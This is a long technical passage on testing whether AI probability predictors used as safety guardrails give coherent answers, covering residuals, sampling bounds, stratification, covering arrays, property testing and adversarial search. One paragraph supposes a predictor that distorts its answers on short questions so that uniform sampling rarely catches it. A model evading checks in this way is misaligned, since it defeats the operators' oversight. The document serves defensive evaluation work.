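Some bundles pass no matter what the predictor does. When all the right answers are close to 0, a predictor that returns 0.01 for everything will satisfy total probability. Potash therefore kept only cases in which the target and the hidden cause both have probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. That filter works for comparing models, but it would remove the operator's question, whose right answer is 0.076.

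For rare risks, the tester can keep the bundle and measure the residual in log-odds, but the result depends on how extreme answers are clipped. Potash clips answers to between 0.01 and 0.99 before taking log-odds, and 6.6% to 9.6% of each model's answers lie at or beyond these limits. Clipping prevents an answer of 0 from producing an infinite residual, but it hides disagreements between very small probabilities. If a predictor returned 0.0001 directly and its other answers implied 0.009, the residual would be zero with clipping and about 4.5 without it. A guardrail that blocks actions at a risk of one in ten thousand needs a much lower limit than 0.01.

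Extreme answers can also make one model look more coherent than another, because probabilities close to 0 or 1 leave little room to miss a sum of 1. Li and colleagues compared Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers yes/no questions with a probability instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. To rule out extreme answers as the reason Jev was more coherent, they repeated the comparison on pairs of questions where the two models gave similar probabilities. Jev was still more coherent.

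Conditions that almost never hold cause a related problem. Suppose a solar storm hits during installation with probability 0.0005. Whether the predictor puts the chance of an outage during a storm at 0.1 or 0.9, the total risk changes by only 0.0004, so total probability cannot tell a sensible answer from an absurd one. Two changes help:

- The tester can use the product rule instead and ask for the probability of "storm and outage". It should be 0.00005 in one case and 0.00045 in the other, which is a difference of 2.2 in log-odds. This only works if the predictor returns enough digits, and Jev returns two decimals.
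- The tester can make the storm part of the context for every question in the bundle. The rest of the bundle then tests the predictor's answers within that supposition, however unlikely it is. The grid example already treats approval this way.

A conditional question can't test coherence if the context rules out its condition. For example, if the supplied log records a confirmed fault, a bet on an outage given no fault always lapses, so any answer to that question is coherent.

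### One question per session

Andrews and Sarkar asked every question in a separate session, because in ordinary use related questions come from different users with no shared context. They also tested questions that shared a prompt, using GPT-OSS-120B. Asking about an event and its complement together lowered the arbitrage profit, while asking together about events with a looser logical connection raised it. Putting all 14 questions in one prompt lowered the profit to roughly what rounding alone would produce.

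This model can therefore make 14 numbers add up when the whole list is in one prompt, but not when it answers each question separately. A guardrail usually asks one question about one proposed step, so it depends on separate answers being coherent, which a tester doesn't measure by asking a whole bundle at once. Asking the questions separately also prevents a predictor from adjusting one answer to fit another, which even a stateless predictor could do within a single prompt.

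Every question in a bundle must have the same context, since the relations only hold for probabilities given the same information. If the tester attaches the supplier's press release to only one question, a coherent predictor can appear incoherent. A fixed context doesn't guarantee coherent answers, though. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes from an imaginary user to their questions, and most of the notes increased incoherence, in some cases tenfold. Even a remark about having had coffee that morning significantly increased it. A note that the user's gut feeling put the probability at around 70% caused one of the largest increases. If such a note pulls every answer toward 70%, the probabilities of an event and its complement will sum to more than 1.

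Adding the observed frequencies of past returns made GPT-OSS-120B more coherent, but adding a news headline about the company made it much less so. Testing with short, clean contexts may therefore make a predictor look more coherent than it will be with long ones. If the operator's guardrail will read full review logs and emails from the supplier, the test questions should contain them too.

The tester also needs a fixed rule for reading replies. Some models give a probability first and then an explanation containing other numbers, and a parser that takes the wrong number creates a large false residual. When Potash applied a corrected parser to the stored replies, 125 of Claude Haiku 5.5's 1,890 answers changed. The tester also needs to retry, or at least count, refusals and replies that a program cannot read, because dropping those bundles without reporting it changes the pool.

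### Wording, and noise that looks like incoherence

A bundle can fail because the predictor's answers are unstable, even if they have no lasting disagreement. One way to allow for this is to assume a noise level. In addition to arbitrage profit, Paleka and colleagues use a measure based on a forecaster that estimates each probability by simulating the event 400 times. They count a violation when the residual is more than 2.58 standard deviations from what such a forecaster would produce. The grid answers, with 0.01 against 0.076, are about six standard deviations out. But the 400 is a convention, and they leave measuring the noise of an actual model to future work.

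Li and colleagues measured the noise in Jev's answers by asking every question twice. For each of 480 statements, they also compared the answer to "the label is X" with the answer to "the label is not X". The sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what the variation between identical requests would produce. Repeating a request can miss noise that comes from wording, because a model that always gives the same answer to one wording may still give a different answer to another. In Andrews and Sarkar's test, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical across five passes, so averaging them removed little incoherence.

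Potash separated wording effects from lasting disagreement by asking part of the pool in three wordings: "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Let r_ik be the residual of bundle i in wording k, with a positive sign when the direct answer is higher than the implied one. Potash models it as

r_ik = μ_i + e_ik,

where μ_i is the part that persists across wordings and e_ik is noise with variance σ². The sample variance of the three residuals, averaged over bundles, estimates σ². Averaging three wordings leaves noise with variance σ²/3, so the squared average for a bundle is too large by that amount. The persistent residual corrects for this:

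persistent² = mean over bundles of (average residual of bundle i)² − σ²/3.

If the result is negative, it counts as zero.

Suppose the grid bundle had residuals of 0.6, −0.1 and 0.1 in three wordings. Their average is 0.2 and their variance is 0.13, so the correction is 0.13/3, or about 0.043. This is slightly more than the squared average of 0.04, so no gap remains beyond noise. If the residuals were −2.0, −2.2 and −2.1, the correction would be only 0.003, and almost all of the squared average of 4.41 would remain. Three wordings give a poor estimate of the noise in one bundle, and Potash uses the formula only across many bundles.

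Potash's test compares two routes to the same probability, a direct answer and an average over possible hidden causes. Scientist AI's predictor is also meant to support both. In one item, three sources with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. The model answers separate questions about whether the plant will close, whether one newspaper is a careful source, whether it is a careless one, and how likely closure is in each case. With K possible causes there are 1 + 2K calls, so five here and seven for a machine with three possible faults. Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts, with these results in log-odds:

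| Model | Mean residual, one wording | Noise between wordings | Persistent residual (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) |
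| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) |

The mean residuals cover 90 items, while the other two columns cover 83 bundles weighted toward harder items, so it is best to compare models within each column. GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual, but GLM's gaps mostly scatter around zero when the wording changes, while Gemini's mostly don't. Asking several times and averaging would help GLM much more than Gemini. The intervals overlap, so this contrast is only suggestive.

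Noise of this size matters to the operator because a log-odds drop of 0.5 lowers a 7.6% risk to 4.8%, below the 5% line. A gap that persists across Potash's three wordings could still come from phrasing, since the wordings differ only in their opening words. Every conditional question uses the same phrase about learning something "from a completely reliable check", and a model that interprets this phrase oddly would do so in all three versions.

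Negation should be checked separately. Li and colleagues asked about the complement of each label both with the word "not" and as an explicit choice between the other two labels. Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities, taken from the first token of its reply, were too low for the complement in both forms, so the word "not" did not cause the error. With this method, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. When the model wrote out its probabilities instead, the average gap fell from 0.293 to 0.122. A test should therefore extract probabilities the same way as the system that will use them.

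### Which relations to include

Paleka and colleagues tested ten relations, which failed at very different rates. The table gives the share of bundles whose arbitrage profit reached their threshold of 0.01. The rates themselves are out of date, but the order of the relations is still informative.

| Relation | GPT-4o mini, news questions | o1-mini, news questions | GPT-4o, questions about 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
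| Product rule | 88% | 66% | 66% |
| Product rule with three statements | 85% | 54% | 65% |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 75% | 63% | 58% |
| Complement | 43% | 52% | 49% |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 38% | 57% | 46% |
| Same question in two wordings | 27% | 53% | 37% |
| Total probability | 27% | 45% | 35% |
| Limits on P(A or B) | 13% | 48% | 36% |
| Limits on P(A and B) | 20% | 23% | 23% |
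| If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 10% | 18% | 7% |

Larger bundles give a bettor more questions to bet on, which somewhat inflates their failure rates. Adjusting for bundle size lowers GPT-4o's failure rate for total probability from 35% to 23%, but the product rule still has the highest rate, at 60%.

The bottom three relations are inequalities, which usually leave a lot of slack. In the grid example, the probability of "fault and outage" must not exceed that of "fault". If the honest answers are 0.06 and 0.2, the probability of the conjunction could more than triple without violating the inequality. An equality fails if either side is too high. Inequalities are worth including mainly when the two sides should be nearly equal, for example when "an outage within 24 hours" implies "an outage within 25 hours".

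For the same reason, it helps to include every part of a decomposition. Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how they were linked. In both kinds of set, four questions were about the probability that one stock's return falls in each of four bins. In a "linked" set, the other four covered all the combinations of one of these bins with another stock's return, so their probabilities have to add up to the bin's probability. In a "dispersed" set, they covered four combinations from different bins, which don't have to add up in this way. The linked sets showed more incoherence, by 0.00097 in arbitrage profit for two stocks and by 0.0021 for two days of the same stock. The second figure is as large as GPT-OSS-120B's average profit on the basic one-day panel. In the grid example, a tester who asks about "outage and fault in the new module" should also ask about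 the remaining cases, so that the sum can be compared with the overall risk.

Potash's results are relevant to total probability, which had a modest failure rate in the older data. When the file stated every number, each model's mean residual was at most 0.055 on the simpler cases, such as the textile plant, the batteries and the machine faults. When the target was a conjunction of several claims, the mean residual reached 0.38 for Haiku and 0.23 for Grok even with every number stated. It rose to 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini when the file described its sources only in words such as "usually". Words alone were not the main difficulty, because six of the seven models stayed between 0.04 and 0.11 on a simpler fault diagnosis that was also described in words. The operator's real questions are more like the hard cases because they involve several uncertain causes and no stated probabilities,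 so the pool should include such bundles.

The models in Potash's test mostly passed simple checks. For the median item, every model's probabilities for the possible causes summed to within 0.02 of 1. Such checks are still worth including because Li and colleagues found that Jev and Qwen3.8-27B failed them in the same season. Jev's separate probabilities for three exclusive labels summed to 1.14 on average. A complement pair needs only two questions, and it exposes faults in wording, parsing or extracting probabilities before the tester spends money on larger bundles. But passing it is weak evidence that a predictor's other probabilities are coherent.

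A large residual is also a sign of error, whichever relation produces it. If the direct and implied answers differ by r in log-odds, at least one of them must be r/2 or more away from the truth. For the grid answers, r is 2.1, so the odds for at least one of the two answers, 1% and 7.6%, are wrong by a factor of at least 2.8. Within each of Potash's models, larger residuals went with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. But the residual doesn't show which answer to trust, so the operator cannot simply replace the 1% with the 7.6%. On items with large residuals, Gemini's implied answers were more often closer to the truth, while DeepSeek's and Haiku's direct answers were.

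The persistent failures in Potash's test were concentrated in particular items. DeepSeek had a median residual of 0.013 but was consistently wrong on a few items. In every model except GLM, whose persistent residual was small, a bias shared by all items accounted for at most a sixth of the squared persistent residual, so subtracting a constant would not have fixed the answers. The number of base statements therefore matters at least as much as the number of relations, because a predictor can satisfy a relation for ten statements about a software update and still violate it for the eleventh.

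## Random samples and systematic designs

The simplest way to choose which bundles to ask is to pick them at random from the pool of candidates. The tester fixes a tolerance for the residual and a *test distribution*, which gives each bundle a probability of being picked. The *violation rate*, e, is the probability that a bundle picked this way has a residual above the tolerance.

### What a clean random sample shows

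One bundle passes with probability 1 − e. If the tester picks m bundles independently, they all pass with probability (1 − e)^m, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − e)^m.

With a violation rate of 1%, this chance is 63% for 100 bundles and 95% for 300.

The same formula gives an upper bound on e when nothing fails. The highest violation rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean sample solves (1 − e)^m = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives m × ln(1 − e) = −3.0, and ln(1 − e) is close to −e when e is small, so

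e ≈ 3/m.

After m clean bundles, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 3/m. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators rely on the same rule. If no participant in a trial of n people has a particular side effect, the upper limit for its risk is 3/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a version for other confidence levels, in which the 3 becomes 4.6 at 99%.

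Rare failures are expensive to exclude. The last column assumes five calls per bundle, as in Potash's test with two possible causes.

| Violation rate to exclude | Clean bundles needed | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1,495 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 14,975 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 150,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | about 1.5 million |

At a thousand calls a second, 1.5 million calls take 25 minutes. Writing 300,000 bundles correctly is much harder, because even if only one bundle in a thousand contained a false link, there would be about 300 spurious failures.

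The 3/m bound also requires that no bundle fails, and no current predictor is that coherent at a strict tolerance. One real failure raises the 95% bound to 4.7/m, and two raise it to 6.3/m. Rare distortions are hard to detect when ordinary errors are common. Suppose noise and honest mistakes push 5% of bundles over the tolerance, and a distortion pushes a further 1 in 1,000 over it. The failure rate rises from 5% to 5.1%, and detecting that difference reliably takes about half a million bundles, even if the tester knows the 5% exactly. The tolerance therefore has to be loose enough that ordinary errors rarely exceed it, but the test will then miss small distortions.

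The formula assumes independent draws. A tester might write ten bundles about each of 300 software updates and set m to 3,000. If the predictor fails on 1% of updates, and on every bundle about them, the sample will show no failures whenever it misses those updates. The probability of that is 0.99^300, or about 5%, but the formula with m = 3,000 would give practically zero. Potash's persistent failures were concentrated in particular items in this way, so it is safer to set m to the number of separate updates.

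The required sample size doesn't depend on the number of possible relations. For a violation rate of 1 in 1,000, 2,995 bundles are enough whether the pool holds ten thousand relations or the 23 billion splitting relations of 20 statements. But the bound limits only the share of relations that fail, so a sample of 2,995 with no violations is compatible with almost 23 million failures in the larger pool.

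### The test distribution and the tolerance

A violation rate describes the predictor only under the test distribution. Suppose 1 bundle in 500 in a broad pool concerns updates to a power grid, and the predictor is incoherent on all of those bundles and no others. Its violation rate on the pool is 0.2%, and a random sample of 1,000 bundles has a 13.5% chance of containing no violations. The violation rate is 100% for a grid operator who asks only about these updates.

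If no bundle is more than r times as likely in the operator's use as in the test, the violation rate in use is at most r times the rate in the test. A test of m bundles with no violations therefore gives a bound of 3r/m on the rate in use. Here r is 500, so 1,000 bundles with no violations give a bound of 1.5, which is uninformative because a rate can't exceed 1.

Drawing uniformly from all possible questions is also biased, in this case toward long questions. There are 3.5 billion conjunctions of 20 statements and their negations, and a typical one mentions 13 or 14 statements. Only 9,921 mention three or fewer, about 1 in 350,000. A uniform sample of a few thousand would consist almost entirely of questions with around a dozen conditions and almost certainly include none of the short ones that people ask.

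The violation rate depends just as much on the tolerance. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' probabilities for one statement, a second statement, and the first statement given the second. The answers were almost never exactly coherent, but a modest adjustment usually made them so. The violation rate would therefore be close to 100% with zero tolerance and low with a generous one.

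*JevBench* (Feng, 2026), a benchmark for models that return probabilities over fixed answers, used a tolerance of 0.05 in plain probability for all 50 of its relations. With that tolerance, an implied outage risk of 0.05 would count as consistent with a direct answer of 0.001. Feng also scored a reference model that ignores its input and spreads probability evenly over the allowed answers. It scored 89.4 out of 100 for coherence, higher than any of the 21 real models, which scored between 56.5 and 83.9. Its accuracy was only 39.8%, which is chance level, so a low violation rate has to be interpreted alongside a measure of accuracy.

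### Stratified sampling

To make sure that rare but important bundles appear, the tester can divide the pool into groups, called *strata*, and draw a chosen number from each. Three divisions are useful for coherence tests:

- Relation type, because failure rates differ greatly between relations.
- Depth, meaning the number of statements that a question's conditions assert or deny.
- Topic, for example software updates, storms and staffing.

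Feng's benchmark has such a design. It tests each of 50 relations once on each of 240 cases from 12 domains, for 12,000 tests in total. For 19 of the 21 models, an answer barely depended on which other questions were in the same request, but no model scored above 32.5 on the relations between a question and its negation. A single average over all relations would hide this contrast. A subset of 1,200 tests ranked the models almost exactly as the full set did (a rank correlation of 0.983), so a tenth of the tests was enough for comparing models. The subset is much weaker for ruling out failures. Finding no failures in 240 tests of a relation puts an upper bound of 1.2% on its failure rate, compared with about 12% for 24 tests.

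If stratum h makes up a share w_h of the test distribution and has violation rate e_h, the overall rate is the weighted sum Σ w_h e_h. The tester estimates each e_h from its own sample and then combines them, so giving a small stratum many tests does not bias the total. When all the samples are clean, the overall bound is about

3 × (largest value of w_h / m_h),

where m_h is the number of bundles from stratum h. The worst case puts all the violations in the stratum with the fewest tests relative to its share. If the tests are proportional to the shares, this reduces to 3/m.

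In the earlier example, 1,000 bundles drawn in proportion would include two about grid updates. If both are clean, they exclude only failure rates above 78% for that stratum. If the tester instead gives half the bundles to grid updates and finds no failures, the bound for that stratum falls to 0.6%, while the overall bound rises only from 0.3% to 0.6%.

Separate bounds for many strata each need a higher confidence level. With 20 strata at 95%, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 64%. Using 99.75% for each bound keeps this chance below 5%, and the bound becomes 6/m_h.

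### Importance sampling

Strata fix how many bundles come from each group. *Importance sampling* works with any pair of distributions. The tester draws from a distribution q that favours suspicious bundles, then corrects for this by weighting each failure. If p is the distribution of interest, the estimate of the violation rate under p is

(1/m) × Σ p(b)/q(b), summed over the failed bundles b.

A failing bundle that is ten times as likely under q as under p counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimate is right on average, provided q gives some probability to every bundle that could fail.

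Suppose updates with an incomplete code review are 1 in 1,000 bundles under p, and the predictor fails on 10% of those and on nothing else. The violation rate is 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 ordinary draws would probably contain no failures. If the tester takes half the draws from p and half from the updates with incomplete reviews, about 50 of the 1,000 bundles fail. Each has a weight of about 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 500,000 bundles to collect 50 failures.

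The gain depends on the tester's suspicion being right. Taking half the draws from p limits the loss when the suspicion is wrong, because no weight can then exceed 2. After a clean sample, the bound is 6/m instead of 3/m. Without that half, draws from q might almost never include the bundles that fail, and a clean result would be nearly worthless.

### Covering arrays

Random draws can miss combinations of conditions that a planned design would include. A predictor might give coherent answers in general about updates and about new suppliers, but incoherent ones when the supplier is new and the code review is clean. To catch this, a tester has to put both conditions into the same context.

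A *covering array of strength t* is a list of contexts in which every combination of values of any t statements appears at least once. Ten yes/no statements allow 1,024 contexts. They contain 45 pairs of statements, and each pair has four combinations, which makes 180 combinations to cover. Six contexts are enough:

| Context | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
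| 1 | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

Both A ("the supplier is new") and B ("the code review came back clean") hold in contexts 2 and 3, only A holds in context 4, only B holds in context 5, and neither holds in contexts 1 and 6. The tester asks the four-question outage bundle in each of the six contexts, which takes 24 calls.

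The construction comes from Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*. Every statement is false in the first context. Each statement is true in exactly three of the other five contexts, and no two statements share the same three. Any two statements are both true in at least one context, because two sets of three can't fit into five contexts without overlapping. Each is also true in a context where the other is false, because their sets differ. There are ten ways to choose three contexts from five, so six contexts can cover ten statements but not eleven.

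For ten statements, Lawrence and colleagues give a minimum of 12 contexts to cover all triples and 24 to cover all sets of four. The exact minimum is unknown for larger sets, but it lies between 48 and 56 for sets of five and between 96 and 116 for sets of six. Covering all sets of t statements takes at least 2^t contexts, because t statements alone have that many combinations. For a fixed t, however, the minimum grows only with the logarithm of the number of statements.

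Covering every combination takes more contexts when they are chosen at random. A given combination of two statements appears in a random context a quarter of the time, so six random contexts miss it with probability 0.75^6, or 18%. On average, that leaves 32 of the 180 combinations uncovered. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) compared random tests with arrays from their own software. For ten yes/no variables, covering all pairs took 18 random tests, against 10 with the software. Triples took 61 against 20, and sets of four took 150 against 42.

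The tester has to exclude impossible combinations, such as a clean review and a log entry recording that the review failed. Kuhn and colleagues' software allows such constraints. Contexts in which every statement is true or false also differ from real questions, which leave most things unmentioned. Adding "not mentioned" as a third value fixes this, but covering every pair of statements then takes at least nine contexts, and covering every triple takes at least 27.

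### Evidence from software testing

Covering arrays work well if failures depend on only a few conditions at a time. Kuhn and colleagues collected studies of software failures and counted how many variables had to take particular values to trigger each failure. The table gives the percentage of failures that involve at most the stated number of variables.

| Software | 1 variable | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
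|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| TCAS (aircraft collision avoidance) | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

Researchers planted the errors in the TCAS software, while the others occurred naturally. Testing pairs of variables catches between about half and nearly all of the failures, and no failure in these studies took more than six variables to trigger. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls testing combinations of four to six variables "effectively exhaustive", but adds that nothing guarantees finding every defect.

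It is unclear how far this carries over to a trained predictor. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that one reason for the pattern is that programs contain few complicated branching conditions. Of 7,685 branching statements in avionics software, 74% tested a single variable and 99% tested four or fewer. A neural network has no such statements. Its failures might still depend mostly on one or two features of the context, but the software data do not establish that.

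The last few faults are also harder to trigger than the data suggest. Kuhn and colleagues point out that as developers remove the easy failures, the rest may need more variables to trigger. The same is probably true of a predictor trained on earlier coherence tests.

A small array can miss a trigger that needs many conditions because it contains few of the possible combinations. Any six statements have 64 combinations. An array of 24 contexts that covers every set of four statements includes at most 24 of those 64, so it misses at least 40 possible triggers. The six-context array includes at most six. Raising the strength to six would cover all 64 but take at least 96 contexts, and covering every trigger that needs all ten conditions would take all 1,024. No strength is enough if the trigger depends on something the tester didn't include as a statement, such as the name of the supplier's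 chief engineer.

Switching "yes" and "no" throughout any column leaves the array valid, so a tester can pick the columns to switch at random before each use. Over repeated rounds, the tests then cover many high-order combinations that a fixed array would never include. Random contexts have a similar advantage. In one comparison by Kuhn and colleagues, random tests covered 50% of the four-way combinations and a pairwise array of the same size covered 43%, though the array covered slightly more triples. The random tests also detected slightly more failures.

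### From random checks to a statement about the answers

So far, a clean result has only put an upper limit on the share of failing relations, but the operator would rather know how far the predictor's answers are from a coherent set. Small checks don't always establish this, as the ring of substations showed, where nine of ten links fit together perfectly. In some problems, however, a low failure rate on small random checks proves that the whole function is nearly right. Researchers in *property testing*, a branch of computer science, look for such problems. A tester must use only a few queries to distinguish objects that have a property from objects that are far from having it.

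The standard example is the linearity test of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld. It applies to functions f that take a string of n bits and return one bit. Strings are added position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0. The function is *linear* if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y. A linear function returns 1 exactly when a fixed selection of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. For example, if f uses the first and third bits, then f(110) = 1, f(011) = 1 and f(101) = 0. This fits the definition because 110 + 011 = 101 and 1 + 1 = 0.

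The test has three steps:

1. Pick x and y at random.
2. Ask for f(x), f(y) and f(x + y).
3. Reject f if the first two answers do not add up to the third.

A linear function always passes. *High Dimensional Expanders and Property Testing* (2013) cites a bound showing that if f differs from every linear function on at least a fraction ε of inputs, each round fails with probability at least 2ε/9. Later work has improved the constant. After 3,000 rounds with no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, and therefore that f agrees with some linear function on all but 0.45% of inputs. This takes 9,000 queries whether n = 20, with about a million inputs, or n = 100, with about 10^30. *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (2024) notes that a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε is enough, and that every test needs at least on the order of 1/ε queries.

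A vote connects the local checks to the global structure of f. For any x, each y gives an estimate of what f(x) should be, namely f(x + y) + f(y). If the test rarely fails, nearly all the estimates agree, and the most common estimate at each x defines a linear function close to f.

The same idea can repair a wrong answer. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) proves that if f is within ε of a linear function, then f(x + r) + f(r) for a random r gives that function's value at x with probability at least 1 − 2ε. This works even when f(x) is wrong, because x + r and r are each uniformly random strings, and each has a chance of at most ε of landing on an error.

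### Nearby results for probabilities

No theorem this strong appears to be known for coherent probabilities in general. Several results come close, but each lacks something a tester would need.

Ho and Kania (2026), in *A New Bound for the Kalton-Roberts Constant*, study functions f that assign a number to every event. Suppose that for every two events A and B that cannot both happen,

|f(A) + f(B) − f(A or B)| ≤ Δ.

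Then some exactly additive assignment lies within 18.71Δ of f on every event. This bound does not depend on the number of atoms, so small errors cannot build up without limit as the number of events grows. The additive assignment may give some events slightly negative values. The constant is also large, so a gap of 0.01 per pair allows an error of up to 0.19, far too much for an operator with a 5% limit. Earlier work had shown that the constant can't be less than 3.

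More importantly, the condition covers every such pair, so checking a random sample does not establish that it holds. Four statements have 16 atoms, and each atom can belong to A, to B or to neither, which gives 43 million ordered pairs. Five statements give 1.9 × 10^15.

*Distribution-Free Testing of Linear Functions on R^n* (Fleming and Yoshida, 2019) uses random checks to test whether a real-valued function is linear. It measures distance from linearity under any distribution the tester can sample, which suits a case where only the operator's own mix of questions matters. Detecting a function at distance ε or more takes on the order of (1/ε) × log(1/ε) queries, whatever the dimension n. If the tester sees only the values at randomly drawn points and can't choose related ones, it needs on the order of n samples. A log of the predictor's past answers to unconnected questions is therefore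 a poor substitute for sets of linked questions. But the test requires exact equality, which no predictor achieves, and it applies to sums of vectors rather than to statements.

A comparable theorem exists for one family of questions. *Testing submodularity and other properties of valuation functions* (Blais and Bommireddi, 2016) shows that a constant number of queries can test several properties of functions on sets, including whether f is a *coverage function*, which gives each set the total weight of what its members cover. Suppose we ask "does at least one of the substations in S lose power?" for every group S drawn from n substations. The coherent answers are exactly the coverage functions whose values don't exceed 1, because each answer is the total probability of the atoms in which some member of S fails. A tester could therefore check all 2^n answers with a number of queries that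 depends on the desired precision but not on n. The guarantee concerns the average distance from coherent answers over all groups, and doesn't apply to conjunctions or conditional questions.

The linearity argument does not apply directly here, because the linked questions are too similar to the original. In the total-probability check, the direct question and both conditional ones are about outages, so a predictor that always understates the probability of outages can get all three wrong together. The linearity test avoids this problem because each extra query is a random string that, taken alone, is independent of x.

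### Close on most questions

Even the linearity theorem allows errors on a small share of inputs, and the errors can be anywhere. For a predictor, that small share can include every input of interest. If a theorem guaranteed that the answers to the 3.5 billion conjunctions of 20 statements were coherent except for up to 1 in 100,000, there could still be 35,000 bad answers. That is more than three times the number of conjunctions that mention three statements or fewer.

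A predictor could exploit this gap by answering every conjunction of up to three statements from one coherent but distorted set of probabilities and answering all longer ones honestly. Only the splitting relations that connect a conjunction of three statements to conjunctions of four could then fail, and these are 1 in 150,000 of the total. A tester sampling uniformly would need about 450,000 bundles to have a 95% chance of drawing one. A tester who stratifies by depth would draw from that group on purpose, and a few bundles would expose the distortion if it were large enough to exceed the tolerance there.

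## Searching for bundles that fail

Drawing extra bundles from a suspect group helps only if the tester knows which group to suspect. In a search, the tester starts with some bundles and uses the worst results to choose what to ask next. This can find rare failures with far fewer questions than random sampling. But the share of failures among the bundles asked no longer estimates the violation rate, because the tester picked them for being likely to fail.

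### What to maximise

A search is an optimisation problem with a constraint. Among all bundles b whose logical link holds, the tester looks for the highest value of

s(b) = | average over wordings k of r_k(b) |,

where r_k(b) is the residual in wording k. Because of the average, a gap counts only if it persists when the wording changes. Three wordings of the four grid questions take 12 calls, so it is cheaper to ask one wording first and add the others only when the residual is large. A tester who suspects the predictor of understating outages can drop the absolute value and look only for bundles whose direct answer is lower than the implied one.

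The search can instead score bundles by arbitrage profit, which makes different relations easier to compare. But arbitrage profit measures absolute differences in probability, so it favors bundles with mid-range probabilities. A log-odds score favors tiny probabilities, where a change in the last decimal place produces a large residual.

Enforcing the constraint is harder than computing the score, because if the search edits the questions, the tester has to check the link again after every edit. Editing only the context that all the questions share avoids most of this work, since the law of total probability and the product rule hold in any context. The context still has to be something the predictor might meet in use. A note telling the predictor to answer 0.9 to every question would make its probabilities for an event and its complement sum to 1.8, but this would reveal little about its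 coherence on the operator's ordinary questions.

### Editing what already fails

The simplest search, *hill climbing*, starts from a known failure and repeatedly makes a small change, keeping it if the score rises. For example, a tester might start with an ordinary grid update whose residual is 0.3. Adding "the supplier is new" might raise the residual to 0.9, adding "the update is urgent" might lower it, and adding "the code review came back clean" might then raise it to 2.1. Removing the additions one at a time shows which ones matter.

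Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, applied this idea to language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. If sentence s₁ contradicts s₂, then s₂ must contradict s₁. Their score for this rule is

max(0, P(s₁ contradicts s₂) − P(s₂ contradicts s₁)),

which nobody needs the right answer to compute. They took ordinary sentences and changed a word, deleted a phrase, or inserted a phrase from elsewhere. They kept edits that raised the score, provided that a separate language model still found the sentences plausible. One such search raised the score from 0.00 to 0.99 and ended with the sentences "A dog swims in the water" and "A dog is swimming outside".

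Failures carry over between models, so a tester can start a search on a new predictor from failures found on an older one. Minervini and Riedel found this in three models that are now long out of date. They selected the 100 test pairs on which one model, DAM, was most inconsistent, and asked each pair in both orders. DAM's accuracy was 47%, against 86% on the ordinary test set. The accuracy of the other two models, which were not used to select the pairs, fell from 87% to 72% and from 81% to 56%.

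Hill climbing fails when no single edit changes the residual. For example, adding only a new supplier or only a clean review might leave the residual unchanged, while adding both raises it. Starting from the contexts of a covering array avoids this problem, because each pair of conditions already appears together in at least one context.

### Random against directed search in chess

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) contains the clearest early comparison of random and directed search. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr looked for mistakes in three kinds of system whose answers humans cannot grade: chess engines, language models that forecast events, and models that make legal decisions.

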